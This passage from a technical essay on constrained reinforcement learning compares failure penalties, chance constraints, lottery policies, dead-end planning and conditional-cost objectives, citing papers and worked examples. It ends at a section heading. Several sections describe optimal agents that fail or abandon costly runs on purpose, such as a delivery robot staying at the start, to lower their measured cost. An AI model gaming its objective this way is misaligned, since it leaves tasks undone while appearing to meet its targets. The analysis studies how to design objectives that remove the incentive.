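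With a penalty, the designer does not directly set the failure probability, which remains unknown until someone computes or measures it. Ono and colleagues consider this a serious drawback for space missions, where the people responsible usually want an explicit limit. Before the two Mars Exploration Rovers entered the atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct each rover's course by checking whether the probability of a safe landing was above a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. They could not have used a penalty for crashing, in units of fuel or scientific value, to determine whether they had met either threshold.

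A large enough penalty does give a guarantee when some policy never fails. The optimal policy under the penalty must do at least as well as that safe policy, so its expected fines can't exceed what it saves by taking risks. This gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{unsafe})\le\frac{C_{\text{safe}}-C_{\min}}{M}$$

where $C_{\text{safe}}$ is the lowest average cost without any failures and $C_{\min}$ the lowest average cost overall. A penalty of at least $(C_{\text{safe}}-C_{\min})/\delta$ therefore keeps failures within $\delta$. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves a bound of this kind for limits on the accumulated safety cost of a run.

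The guarantee can be wasteful. For the mower, the two costs are 10 and 2, so with a limit of 10% the formula gives a penalty of 80. With that penalty, the mower goes round both beds every time and uses 10 units, although 6.6 would have met the limit. A penalty of 32 would have been enough, but finding that number requires solving the constrained problem first.

The same paper also proves the converse: the optimal policy under a given penalty is also optimal under some chance constraint. Suppose the optimal policy fails with probability 19%. If another policy failed no more often and cost less, its total of cost and penalties would be lower, so the first policy wouldn't have been optimal. The mower with a penalty of 20 therefore behaves exactly like a mower with a limit of 19%, and both drive straight through the second bed once they have flattened the first. Switching to a penalty yields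 the same kind of policy, but the designer, rather than the limit, now determines how much a failure adds to the total, and can set that amount high enough that giving up doesn't reduce the total.

In machine learning, the right penalty has proved hard to guess. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) compared a constrained training method with fixed penalties on a task for a simulated four-legged robot. With a penalty of 1, the robot maximised its reward but incurred very large safety costs. When the penalty was 5, it avoided those costs but never learned to earn any reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) found that the same penalties led to very different behaviour on different robots, because some tasks give much more reward than others. It also notes that rewards grow during training, so a penalty that suits a trained agent may outweigh the rewards of an untrained one,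 which then learns only to avoid penalties.

These are partly failures of learning. According to *Safe Value Functions* (2021), any sufficiently large penalty makes the optimal behaviour safe in theory, but in practice a very large one can discourage exploration and make the problem hard to solve numerically. The best choice is therefore the smallest penalty that makes the optimal behaviour safe. Its size depends on the discount factor, how the system moves and the rewards.

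Marchesini and colleagues still prefer penalties. With a penalty, the problem remains an ordinary MDP, so any standard learning algorithm can handle it, including those that learn only action values and so don't fit the usual constrained methods. The agent also doesn't need to learn a separate estimate of the safety cost, which would require visiting many unsafe states. Both arguments concern training and would apply even if agents never failed on purpose.

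A fixed penalty for failure works best at preventing deliberate failure when the chance of success is about the same in every situation. In the one-step problem, the penalty has to exceed 1 divided by the probability that trying succeeds, which is 2 at a probability of 50% and 200 at 0.5%. A designer who wants the agent to keep trying even at 0.5% has to set the penalty above 200, and the same penalty then applies to every other risk the agent faces. Suppose that in an ordinary situation, trying succeeds half the time at a cost of 1, and a slower method succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of 20. With a penalty above 190, the agent will always choose the slower method, adding 19 units of cost to raise its chance of success by ten percentage points.

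## A three-state problem in which a coin toss at the start is optimal

In the one-step problem, the optimal policy was a coin toss between trying and giving up. A coin toss can also be optimal when failing earns nothing. Saber Omidi, Momotaz Begum, Marek Petrik and Se Young Yoon give an example with a start, a goal and a forbidden state in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*. At the start, the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or try. A try leaves it at the start with probability 0.9, takes it to the forbidden state with probability $0.1\beta$, and takes it to the goal with probability $0.1(1-\beta)$. The agent can't leave the goal or the forbidden state. The task, which has no deadline, is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal while limiting the probability of ever entering the forbidden state.

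Let $\beta$ be 0.2 and the limit 0.16. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities every time it visits a state, so here it tries with some fixed probability $q$ at each step. For any $q$ above zero,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{forbidden})=\frac{0.02\,q}{0.02\,q+0.08\,q}=0.2$$

Trying less often only delays the outcome, so every stationary policy that ever tries breaks the limit. The only other stationary policy waits forever and never reaches the goal.

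The agent does far better if, before the first step, it draws "always try" with probability 0.8 or "always wait" with probability 0.2, and then sticks to the draw. It fails with probability $0.8\times 0.2=0.16$ and reaches the goal with probability $0.8\times 0.8=0.64$. No policy that satisfies the safety constraint can do better, because each try is four times as likely to end in the goal as in the forbidden state.

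The agent gains nothing by entering the forbidden state, and trying would be just as attractive if that state were unreachable, so the coin toss is not gaming by the definition used so far. It is still a problem because it meets the limit only on average over its two outcomes.

### How large the gap can get

Omidi and colleagues prove that the lottery's advantage over the best permitted stationary policy can come arbitrarily close to 1. For any target $\varepsilon$ below 1, they set $\beta=1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and the limit to $\beta(1-\beta)$. Any stationary policy that tries has a failure probability of $\beta$, which exceeds the limit. The lottery tries with probability $1-\beta$, meets the limit exactly, and reaches the goal with probability $(1-\beta)^2=\varepsilon$. With $\beta=0.01$, the limit is 0.99% and the lottery succeeds in about 98% of runs, while the permitted stationary policy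 succeeds in none.

That gap depends on the limit being a hundredth of a percentage point below 1%. If the limit were 1%, always trying would be allowed and would succeed in 99% of runs.

The theorem also compares the lottery only with stationary policies. An agent that counts its tries can do nearly as well without tossing a coin. With $\beta=0.2$, "try 15 times, then wait" fails with probability $0.2\,(1-0.9^{15})\approx 0.159$ and reaches the goal with probability 0.635. A sixteenth try would raise the failure probability to 0.163, above the limit. Counting doesn't help when a single try decides the outcome. If each try led straight to the goal with probability 0.8 and to the forbidden state otherwise, the only deterministic policy within the limit would be to wait forever, while the lottery would still succeed in 64% of runs.

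In a more realistic test, the advantage was much smaller. Omidi and colleagues simulated a ship that has to reach a port in gusty wind without hitting an island or the riverbanks, and that can anchor permanently in shallow water. At a required safety of 93.2%, their policy reached the port with probability 16.0%, against 13.8% for a stationary policy built from the same solution. Over the twelve safety levels they report, the difference was never more than about five percentage points, and the gap to the best stationary policy may be smaller still. The strictest limit, 95% safety, had a larger effect, with the ship anchoring permanently in 87% of runs and reaching the port in only 8%.

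### How a linear program finds the lottery

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of quantities subject to linear restrictions, and standard software solves very large ones. The method of Omidi and colleagues uses two kinds of quantity: the share of time the agent spends on each state and action in the long run, and the traffic through states and actions on the way there. For the three-state problem, this reduces to one unknown, the average number of tries per run, $y$:

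$$\max_{y\ge 0}\ 0.08\,y\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad 0.02\,y\le 0.16,\quad 0.1\,y\le 1$$

The second restriction is that a run can leave the start at most once. The solution is $y=8$, with 64% of runs ending in the goal, 16% ending in the forbidden state and 20% staying at the start forever. An agent that always tries makes 10 tries on average, so choosing "always try" with probability 0.8, and otherwise never trying, gives the required average of 8.

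The general recipe turns the solution into a policy that switches at most once, at a random time. The agent begins by trying, and before each step it switches permanently to waiting with probability $0.2/8.2$, or about 2.4%. This gives the same 64% and 16% as the draw at the start, but spreads the randomness over the run.

### Why two policies are enough

Every deterministic policy can be plotted as a point, with its safety on one axis and its average cost on the other. A mixed policy that randomly picks one of two policies lies on the straight line between their points, at a position set by the probabilities. Mixed policies therefore fill in all the gaps between the points. As Schmid and colleagues showed in 2023, the lowest cost for each level of safety forms a convex curve, which never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.

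An optimum under one limit lies on this curve. It is either a deterministic policy or a point on a straight segment between two of them, so an optimal mixture never needs more than two policies. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove more generally that a mixture needs at most one more policy than there are objectives. For cost and safety, that bound is three. A point in the interior of the region can need three policies, but an optimum needs at most two because it lies on the edge.

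The mower illustrates the calculation. Suppose the owner allows 15% of runs to flatten a bed. One policy from the earlier table uses 6.6 units and is safe in 90% of runs, and the next uses 3.9 units and is safe in 81%. To reach 85% exactly, the mower draws the safer one with probability

$$p=\frac{0.85-0.81}{0.90-0.81}\approx 0.44$$

and uses 5.1 units on average. The best permitted deterministic policy still needs 6.6.

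*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) computes such mixtures with two linear programs. The first finds the multiplier, and the second finds all the policies that are optimal for that multiplier. The method then mixes the lowest-cost and the safest of these policies. In one simulated task, a vehicle had to reach a target area in at least 60% of runs. The lowest-cost optimal policy had a cost of 10.45 and succeeded in 51.7% of runs, the safest had a cost of 13.57 and succeeded in 64.0%, and the mixture had a cost of 12.55. In another task, which required staying in a safe area in 90% of runs, both policies met the limit exactly, so no coin toss was needed.

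### Tossing a coin at every state

In a lottery, the agent draws once and keeps the result for the whole run. In *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) instead have the agent toss a new coin at every step. The toss determines which of two actions the agent takes, and both the actions and the odds depend on the current state. Their safety limit also differs, requiring that from every safe state the agent remain safe for the next $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They prove that two actions per state are enough for an optimal stationary policy, and that when $\alpha$ is zero some deterministic policy is optimal.

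In one test, a point had to travel past dangerous regions with a violation probability of at most 17%. The deterministic policy always took a detour and earned an average reward of 0.87. The flipping-based policy sometimes cut through the gap between the regions and earned 1.83. Once the limit rose to about 22%, the deterministic policy could also use the gap, and the flipping-based policy's advantage disappeared.

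This limit covers only the next $T$ steps, so it guarantees less about the whole run. In the three-state problem with a 16% limit and a window of 10 steps, an agent that always tries has a 13% chance of failing within the window. It therefore complies at every step, but 20% of runs eventually fail. With a window of 20 steps, the agent would have to wait about 23% of the time to comply, which delays failures but doesn't prevent any.

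Tossing a coin at every step can reproduce a lottery at the start if the odds may change over time. Main and Randour cite Kuhn's theorem, by which the two kinds of randomness are equivalent when policies can remember the full history. To match the lottery in the three-state problem, an agent still at the start would try with probability 0.80 at the first step, 0.58 at the eleventh and 0.33 at the twenty-first. Fixed odds cannot do this, which is a problem for the practical version of the flipping method. Shen and colleagues train policies under various limits and use a linear program to choose two of them and a fixed weight. The program averages each policy's results over whole runs, as if one policy were drawn at the start of each run, but their algorithm draws between the two again at every step. In the three-state problem, drawing "try" with probability 0.8 at every step gives a 20% failure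 rate instead of the lottery's 16%.

### A limit for the fleet or for each run

Suppose a company operates 1,000 agents under the lottery. About 800 of them try, 640 reach the goal and 160 fail, so the fleet meets its 16% limit. Schmid and colleagues likewise read the constraint as a statement about infinitely many trials from the same initial state. On that reading, the lottery doesn't game the constraint, because every agent faces the same 16% risk before the draw, and the draw is one more chance event, like a slip on the lawn.

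Someone who depends on a single agent may disagree. Once the draw is "try", that agent faces a 20% risk, which breaks the limit if it is checked at that point. Bad weather can also push a run's risk above the average, but unlike the weather, the coin was the designer's choice, and the agent could still wait after the toss. The objection is strongest when there will be only one run. The Mars rover Spirit, for example, had a landing threshold of 91%. A coin toss between a plan with a 96% chance of success and one with an 86% chance would meet that threshold on average, but it is hard to imagine the operators going ahead after the coin had picked the 86% plan.

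The gap between the two readings depends on the policies in the mixture. In the one-step problem, a run that draws "give up" is certain to fail, although the limit requires 25% safety. If every drawn policy had to meet the limit on its own, the agent would always try, and the deliberate failures would disappear. In the three-state problem, the excess is four percentage points, mostly because the policy is drawn at the start. Under the random switch, an agent still in the start state faces a 16% risk before each toss and 16.4% just after a toss whose result is to continue. The agent that stops after 15 tries never faces more than 15.9% while in the start state, and its chance of success is only half a percentage point lower. Stopping after 15 tries looks like the better policy for this problem, unless the designer cares only about the fleet.

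If the limit has to hold again at every history the policy can reach, the single-run reading becomes part of the constraint and the coin toss no longer helps. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) explains that mixing a risky action with a safe one brings the average within the limit at the current step, but the limit is still violated one step later if the agent took the risky action. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that every policy in a permitted mixture must be permissible on its own under such a constraint, so the agent can use the best of them. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a similar result for limits on accumulated cost that must hold at all times in every run. For any randomised policy, some deterministic policy has no higher cost and at least as much reward.

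### Would banning randomness help?

Designers also have reasons unrelated to gaming to avoid coin tosses. Besides those Ayton and Williams gave, *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) cites accountability, and adds that random behaviour makes machines harder to debug and can endanger people who intervene manually. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random.

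The loss in performance varies widely. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) measured it for agents that see the state only through noisy observations. The loss was negligible in most instances, but many policies for tasks without an end became substantially worse. Sometimes no deterministic policy is good enough. Main and Randour describe a commuter who can cycle or wait for trains during a strike, and wants to be on time with a probability above 90% and travel for less than 27 time units on average. No deterministic plan achieves both goals, but a mixture of two does. In an example from *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (2022), the only deterministic policy that satisfies the constraints has a value of zero.

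Banning randomization also makes the problem harder to solve. Finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost constraint is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time, although *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* shows how to get close to the optimum efficiently. The multiplier also becomes less reliable, because the trade-off curve can have dents without mixtures. Schmid and colleagues warn that strong duality may then fail. In the version of the three-state problem where one try decides the outcome, the best multiplier is 4, which gives a predicted success probability of 0.64, but the best permitted deterministic policy has a success probability of zero.

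Banning randomized policies doesn't reliably stop deliberate failure. In the basic one-step problem, the ban forces the agent to try every time. In a variant where the agent first learns whether conditions are good or bad, the best deterministic policy is to try only in good conditions. This gives 30% safety, more than the required 25%, at half the cost of always trying. The agent still gives up on purpose in half of all runs, but the conditions determine when, instead of a coin toss. The mower also doesn't need to randomize to drive through the second bed after flattening the first, and a cave rover in a later section misbehaves under a deterministic policy too.

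## Planners that can hit dead ends and count cost only on successful runs

In many planning tasks, a run succeeds only if it reaches a goal, such as a loading dock or a landing site. The standard model is the stochastic shortest path problem, an MDP in which the agent must reach the goal at the lowest average total cost. It assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) points out that this assumption excludes a rover on Mars or a robot in a building with staircases. Both can enter a dead end, a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal.

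If some policy avoids every dead end from the start, the problem is easy to fix by giving dead ends an infinite cost. Any policy that risks one then has an infinite average cost and is ruled out. But if every policy carries some risk of a dead end, they all have an infinite average cost, so we can't use the average to rank them.

### Cheap dead ends

Giving dead ends zero cost makes the average costs finite again, but the policy with the lowest average may be terrible. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example with three main actions at the start. Actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ lead straight to the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise to an intermediate state. Action $a_3$ leads to a dead end with probability 0.9 and otherwise to the same intermediate state. From the intermediate state, the agent incurs a cost of 1 and reaches the goal or the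 dead end with equal probability. The three actions cost 1, 2 and −1 respectively, so $a_3$ earns a small reward.

| First action | Runs that reach the goal | Average cost over all runs | Average cost over successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 95% | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| $a_2$ | 95% | 2.1 | 2.05 |
| $a_3$ | 5% | −0.9 | 0 |

Minimising the average cost over all runs selects $a_3$, which fails 95% of the time. The cost of $a_3$ is negative, but any cost below 1 would give the same result. Counting only the successful runs also selects $a_3$, because the few runs that succeed after it have the lowest cost.

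If each further step in the dead end had a cost of 1, all the averages would be infinite again. Planners often respond by discounting later costs, but then the discount factor determines the penalty for failing, even though nobody chose that penalty. An endless cost of 1 per step adds up to 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and to 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

### A charge for giving up

Kolobov and colleagues propose setting that price openly, as a charge $D$. Charging it only in dead ends has an odd consequence. Suppose $D$ is 100 and a state has a single action, which costs 1.01 and reaches the goal 1% of the time. The expected cost from that state is $1.01+0.99\times 100=100.01$, so it counts as worse than a dead end even though the agent could still succeed. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent pay $D$ and stop in any state. The lowest expected cost from state $s$ is then

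$$J(s)=\min\Big\{D,\ \min_a\Big[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J(s')\Big]\Big\}$$

where $C(s,a)$ is the cost of action $a$ and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that it leads to $s'$. The agent gives up as soon as finishing would cost more than $D$ on average.

Sometimes this is what the designer wants. Kolobov and colleagues imagine someone who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get them there in time, while a regular flight with a layover might not. Missing the concert would cost only the ticket price, so the regular flight is the sensible choice.

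The charge is also easy to compute with, because giving up works like an extra action that costs $D$ and always leads to the goal. Adding this action turns the task into an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem. Kolobov and colleagues use this to prove that the two classes of problem are equivalent, so the standard algorithms apply with small changes.

As with the fixed penalties discussed earlier, the charge $D$ is difficult to choose. Suppose one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. At $D=4$ they tie, because $1+0.5\times 4=3$, and a solver may return either action. When $D$ is between 2 and 4, the unreliable action is optimal. When $D$ is below 2, the agent gives up without trying.

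### Success first, cost second

Kolobov and colleagues argue that no finite penalty for a dead end is acceptable in planning a climb of Mount Everest, because the dead end is a climber's death. They and Teichteil-Königsbuch independently arrived at the same rule, which is to find the policies with the highest probability of success and, among those, choose the one with the lowest average cost over successful runs.

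$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi_{\max}}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{cost}\mid\text{goal}],\qquad \Pi_{\max}=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{goal})$$

Such a rule is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. In the table above, $a_3$ loses on the first criterion, and $a_1$ beats $a_2$ because its cost is lower.

The computation has two stages too. The planner first finds $P^*(s)$, the highest achievable probability of success from each state. It then keeps only the actions that achieve this probability and replaces their transition probabilities with

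$$T'(s,a,s')=\frac{T(s,a,s')\,P^*(s')}{P^*(s)}$$

These are the transition probabilities given that the run will eventually succeed. Dead ends get probability zero, which leaves an ordinary shortest path problem. After $a_1$, for example, a successful run goes straight to the goal with probability $0.9/0.95\approx 0.947$ and passes through the intermediate state with probability 0.053. Its average cost is therefore $1+0.053\times 1\approx 1.05$.

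Kolobov and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is always enough. Teichteil-Königsbuch proves that for any such policy, the success probability and the cost over successful runs converge to finite values, whatever the problem's structure. If all costs are positive, he shows how to find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

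Kolobov and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently large charge $D$ leads to exactly the same policies. They know of no principled way to determine how large $D$ must be, but a guess of 500 was enough in all 21 of their test problems. Solving the version with the charge was also at least ten times as fast as using the two-stage method.

*Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) keeps success as the first priority but minimises the average cost over all runs, including failed ones. Suppose two policies each succeed half the time. One costs 1 in successful runs and 100 in failed ones, and the other always costs 2. The first policy has the lower cost over successful runs, but its average over all runs is 50.5, so the paper's rule selects the second. The paper's algorithms were up to ten times as fast as earlier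 ones.

An agent that maximizes its chance of success before minimizing cost has no reason to fail on purpose, but it will accept any increase in cost for a tiny increase in that chance. Suppose one route costs 10 and succeeds in 99% of runs, while another costs 1,000 and succeeds in 99.001%. The agent will choose the second route. A penalty for failure would lead to the same choice if it were more than 99 million. The agent will choose the second route even if the designer has stated that 50% success is sufficient, because the rule doesn't allow for such a threshold.

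### Ignoring failed runs

It is tempting to drop the strict priority and keep the other half of the rule: set a limit on the failure probability, then minimise the cost of the runs that succeed. This removes the most obvious reason for failing on purpose, because a failed run can no longer pull down the average by being cheap. There are two ways to write such an objective:

$$\text{PE}_\pi=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\text{cost}\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{goal}}\big],\qquad \text{CE}_\pi=\frac{\text{PE}_\pi}{\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{goal})}$$

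The indicator $\mathbf{1}_{\text{goal}}$ is 1 if the run reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The partial expectation PE therefore counts a failed run as zero, while the conditional expectation CE averages only over successful runs.

Suppose half of all runs face a route costing 1 and the other half a route costing 10. The agent learns which route it has before setting off, both routes always lead to the goal, and abandoning a run costs nothing. The designer requires success in at least 50% of runs.

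If the agent finishes every run, the average cost is 5.5 by either measure. If it abandons all the expensive runs, it still meets the requirement, and the partial expectation falls to $0.5\times 1=0.5$ and the conditional expectation to 1. Under both objectives, the agent therefore does better by deliberately failing half of all runs, although every run could have succeeded.

In the one-step problem, giving up didn't lower the expected cost conditional on success, because every successful run cost the same. When some runs cost more to finish than others, a planner can lower it by giving up on the costly ones. A courier firm judged on its average cost per delivered parcel would likewise benefit from losing parcels that are expensive to deliver, such as those for remote farms.

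A result by Piribauer and Baier (2019), in *Partial and Conditional Expectations in Markov Decision Processes with Integer Weights*, shows exactly which runs are worth abandoning. For any number $\theta$ and any policy that sometimes succeeds, the conditional expectation is below $\theta$ exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(\text{cost}-\theta)\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{goal}}\big]<0$$

Let $\theta$ be the current average. A successful run that costs more than $\theta$ adds a positive amount to this sum, while a failed run adds nothing. So abandoning any run that would cost more than the average improves the objective.

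This can continue for a long time, because each abandoned run lowers the average that the remaining runs are compared with. Suppose there are ten equally likely routes, with costs from 1 to 10. Finishing all of them gives an average cost of 5.5. Abandoning the route that costs 10 lowers the average to 5, which puts the route that costs 6 further above average. Without a limit, the agent eventually finishes only the route that costs 1 and fails in 90% of runs. With a required success rate of 50%, it finishes the five lowest-cost routes, for an average of 3.

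A stricter success requirement reduces the number of runs the agent abandons, but it still abandons the high-cost ones. In the example with two routes, requiring a 90% success rate lets the agent abandon a fifth of the high-cost runs. The partial expectation is then 4.5 and the conditional expectation is 5, both still lower than the expected cost of finishing every run.

| Objective | Finish every run | Abandon the expensive runs | Better choice |
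|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs count as zero | 5.5 | 0.5 | Abandon |
| Average over successful runs | 5.5 | 1 | Abandon |
| Charge of 5 for giving up | 5.5 | 3 | Abandon |
| Charge of 20 for giving up | 5.5 | 10.5 | Finish |
| Success first, then cost | 100% succeed | 50% succeed | Finish |

A penalty for giving up stops the agent from abandoning the run only if the penalty exceeds 10, the cost of the high-cost route, so the designer has to know roughly how much a run can cost. The safety-first rule doesn't require that knowledge, but it would make the agent finish even if the route cost 10,000. The next section describes a weighting that fixes the objective without putting success above everything else.

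### When the best policy has to keep count

Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017) found the same effect with rewards in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*. They mainly wanted to analyse systems, for example to find how long a program can run on average, given that it stops. Ignoring failed runs is reasonable for that purpose, but their opening example shows what happens when an agent optimises an average that leaves them out.

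In half of the runs, the agent earns a reward $r$ and reaches the goal without making any decision. In the other half, it can finish at once with no reward, or gamble. Each gamble adds 1 to the run's reward, then either ends the run in failure or returns the agent to the same choice, with equal probability. With $r=10$, finishing at once gives an average reward of 5 over successful runs. Gambling until the run fails raises that average to 10, because only the runs that earn $r$ succeed and are counted.

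The best policy does slightly better by gambling 12 times and then finishing if the run has survived. Its average is about 10.0005, and it succeeds in just over 50% of runs. In general, the best number of gambles is $r+2$. So the agent must keep count of its gambles, and its decision depends on a reward that it can no longer reach, because that reward affects how well other runs do.

Piribauer and Baier allow both gains and losses. In one of their examples, the agent can stop at any time and keep its score, or play another round that adds 1 or subtracts 2 with equal probability. A run that never stops counts as zero. The best policy is to stop on reaching a score of 2, which happens in about 38% of runs and gives an average of 0.76. In the other 62%, the agent plays forever and gets zero, because stopping would usually record a loss.

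Under the conditional expectation, this example has no best policy. An agent that waits for a score of $k$ averages exactly $k$ over the runs that finish, so raising the target always raises the conditional expectation, even though fewer than 1% of runs finish with a target of 10. Piribauer and Baier note that the partial expectation still gives the agent a reason to succeed often. This holds when success earns a reward, but when the agent minimises a positive cost, the best possible score is zero, and the partial expectation rewards failure even more than the conditional expectation does.

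These objectives are also much harder to compute than the safety-first rule. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether the best conditional expectation exceeds a given number is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even for tasks in which no state can recur. They give an exponential-time method for finding an optimal policy and a polynomial-time test of whether the best value is finite. Piribauer and Baier extend the hardness result to partial expectations. When a run can both gain and lose reward, the best value may be irrational and the optimal policy may need an unbounded counter, but an exponential-time method can approximate the value to any precision. Reversing the signs of the rewards extends these results to minimising costs.

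### What learning methods charge for a failed run

Reinforcement learning researchers study a similar task called minimum-cost reach-avoid, in which an agent must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states and using as little energy or other cost as possible. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) assumes that actions have fully predictable effects and makes success a hard requirement. From a given starting state, a deterministic policy either succeeds or fails, so it can't gain by failing on only some runs. The method adds the remaining cost budget to the state and looks for the smallest budget with which the agent can still reach the goal safely. When the budget was too small, a simulated pendulum saved energy but never reached the upright position. With the smallest sufficient budget, the method achieved success rates comparable to those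 of earlier methods at up to 57% lower cost.

Random disturbances can make it impossible to guarantee success, so the constraint again has to include a risk budget. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires success with probability at least $p$ and minimises the discounted cost over all runs, including failed ones. On its own, this objective would still favour low-cost failures, but the paper requires a success probability of at least $p$ from every state where some policy can achieve it. In all other states, the agent must make success as likely as possible. It therefore can't give up on a run because success is unlikely, as the optimal policy in the fishery did.

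In the example with two routes, this formulation's requirement at every state prevents the agent from abandoning all the expensive runs, because each of them could have succeeded. The agent can still gain from failing by tossing a coin on each route and giving up half the time, which meets the 50% requirement at an average cost of 2.75.

The trained policies didn't use up this allowance. With $p$ set to 0.5, they succeeded in about 78% of runs in the PointGoal navigation task and in about 94% with a simulated hopping robot. Pan and colleagues attribute the high success rates to their training rule, which is designed to improve both cost and success at each update. An exact optimiser of the same objective would not stay so far above the limit if failing more often lowered the cost.

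They also report costs separately for successful and failed runs. A successful run stops accumulating cost when it reaches the target, but a failed one accumulates cost until the time limit. In PointGoal, their method had an average cost of 58.2 in successful runs, 74.1 in failed runs and 61.5 overall. Sauté, an earlier method for constrained problems, had averages of 61.0, 81.8 and 73.6. These averages imply that Sauté succeeded in only about 39% of runs, half as often as the newer method. Comparing only successful runs would hide this difference, because the two methods' average costs in those runs are almost equal.

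Counting a failed run up to the time limit gives failure a high cost only if every step has a cost. In PointGoal, the cost of a step is three times the squared size of the action, so a robot that stands still incurs no cost however long it waits. Pan and colleagues observe that Sauté and another method often kept costs low by staying in safe places without completing the task. Their own method did much the same on the hopping robot when they set $p$ to zero, with the robot barely moving and rarely reaching the target. Values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at a moderate extra cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply while the success rate barely improved.

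## A delivery robot that gives up, and an objective that removes the reason

Even when an objective ignores the cost of failed runs, a planner can lower its average cost by deliberately failing in the runs that would otherwise have the highest cost. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich and several other institutions proposed an objective that can also ignore high-cost successful runs, so the planner gains nothing by failing in them. They tested it on a simulated delivery robot. Some of them had first noticed the problem three years earlier, while looking for an exact way to solve problems with a joint chance constraint.

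### Early reports of the behaviour

In 2023, Schmid and colleagues warned that the optimal policies for such problems can be "controversial" in many applications. When every safe action has a high cost, the optimal policy may choose actions that are likely to violate the constraint. They tested a driving task where the lowest-cost positions were also the unsafe ones. Lowering the required safety from 60% to 10% cut the optimal policy's average cost from 4122 to 1522.

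In their 2024 paper on linear programming, Schmid and colleagues called the behaviour "hedonistic" and suggested that a different definition of safety might help. Their test vehicle had 15 steps to reach a target. The cost was the vehicle's speed summed over those steps, so standing still had zero cost. The lowest-cost policy therefore had zero cost too, and it reached the target in only 0.32% of runs, when random disturbances carried the vehicle there. The safest policy reached it in 88% of runs, at an average cost of 24.87. A planner that needs to succeed in only 60% of runs can therefore lower its average cost by giving up on the target in some of them.

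The 2026 paper by Schmid and colleagues cites two more papers as reports of the behaviour. One is *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint* by Ni and Kamgarpour (2024), who, without a model of the system, train policies to reach a target and avoid unsafe states. They extend the state so the policy can take the run's past into account.

The other is a looser match. In *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) had an agent cross a grid of 625 cells with 45 obstacles. They limited the discounted probability of a collision and a discounted measure of path length. The length measure is 1 if the agent never arrives and 0.396 for the shortest route, ignoring obstacles. When they set the limits so tight that no policy could meet both, their method returned a policy that seemed to pick one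 of two plans at random. One reached the destination by a route that wasn't safe enough, and the other wandered in a part of the grid without obstacles.

The agent wandered because doing so lowered its average collision risk, much as "always wait" did in the three-state problem. It wasn't trying to reduce its cost, since the wandering runs had the highest possible cost. The delivery robot's failures are different because they incur little cost.

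### A robot that stays at the start

The robot moves on a square map 10 units wide and starts near a corner. At each of 15 steps it chooses a heading and a speed between 0 and 3, and random noise disturbs its heading and position. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the target in time without touching an obstacle. Hitting an obstacle and never arriving both count as failures. At least 60% of runs must succeed. The cost is again the summed speed, which represents battery use. Schmid and colleagues computed policies for four maps and simulated each policy 1,000 times.

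Under the usual objective, which averages the cost of all runs, many robots barely leave the start. Failed runs had an average cost between 0.68 and 0.96, depending on the map, which is less than the cost of a single step at a third of full speed. Successful runs had an average cost between 9.21 and 16.38, because the robots that set off took long, cautious routes.

A simplified example shows why caution and giving up go together. Suppose a short route succeeds half the time, using 12 units of battery, and otherwise ends in a crash after 7 units. A long route always succeeds and uses 17. The short route averages 9.5 units per run but 19 per delivery, because crashed robots use battery without delivering anything. The robot can therefore deliver in 60% of runs with the least battery by taking the long route in 60% of them and staying at the start in the rest, for an average of 10.2 units.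 Taking the short route in 80% of runs and the long one in 20% would also deliver in 60%, but would average 11.

The same pattern appeared on a map with a narrow slit between the obstacles. When Schmid and colleagues varied the multiplier under the usual objective, the average cost over all runs rose linearly with the success rate, while the average cost of a successful run stayed the same. Loosening the limit only left more robots at the start and didn't lead to riskier, lower-cost routes.

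### Giving each run a weight

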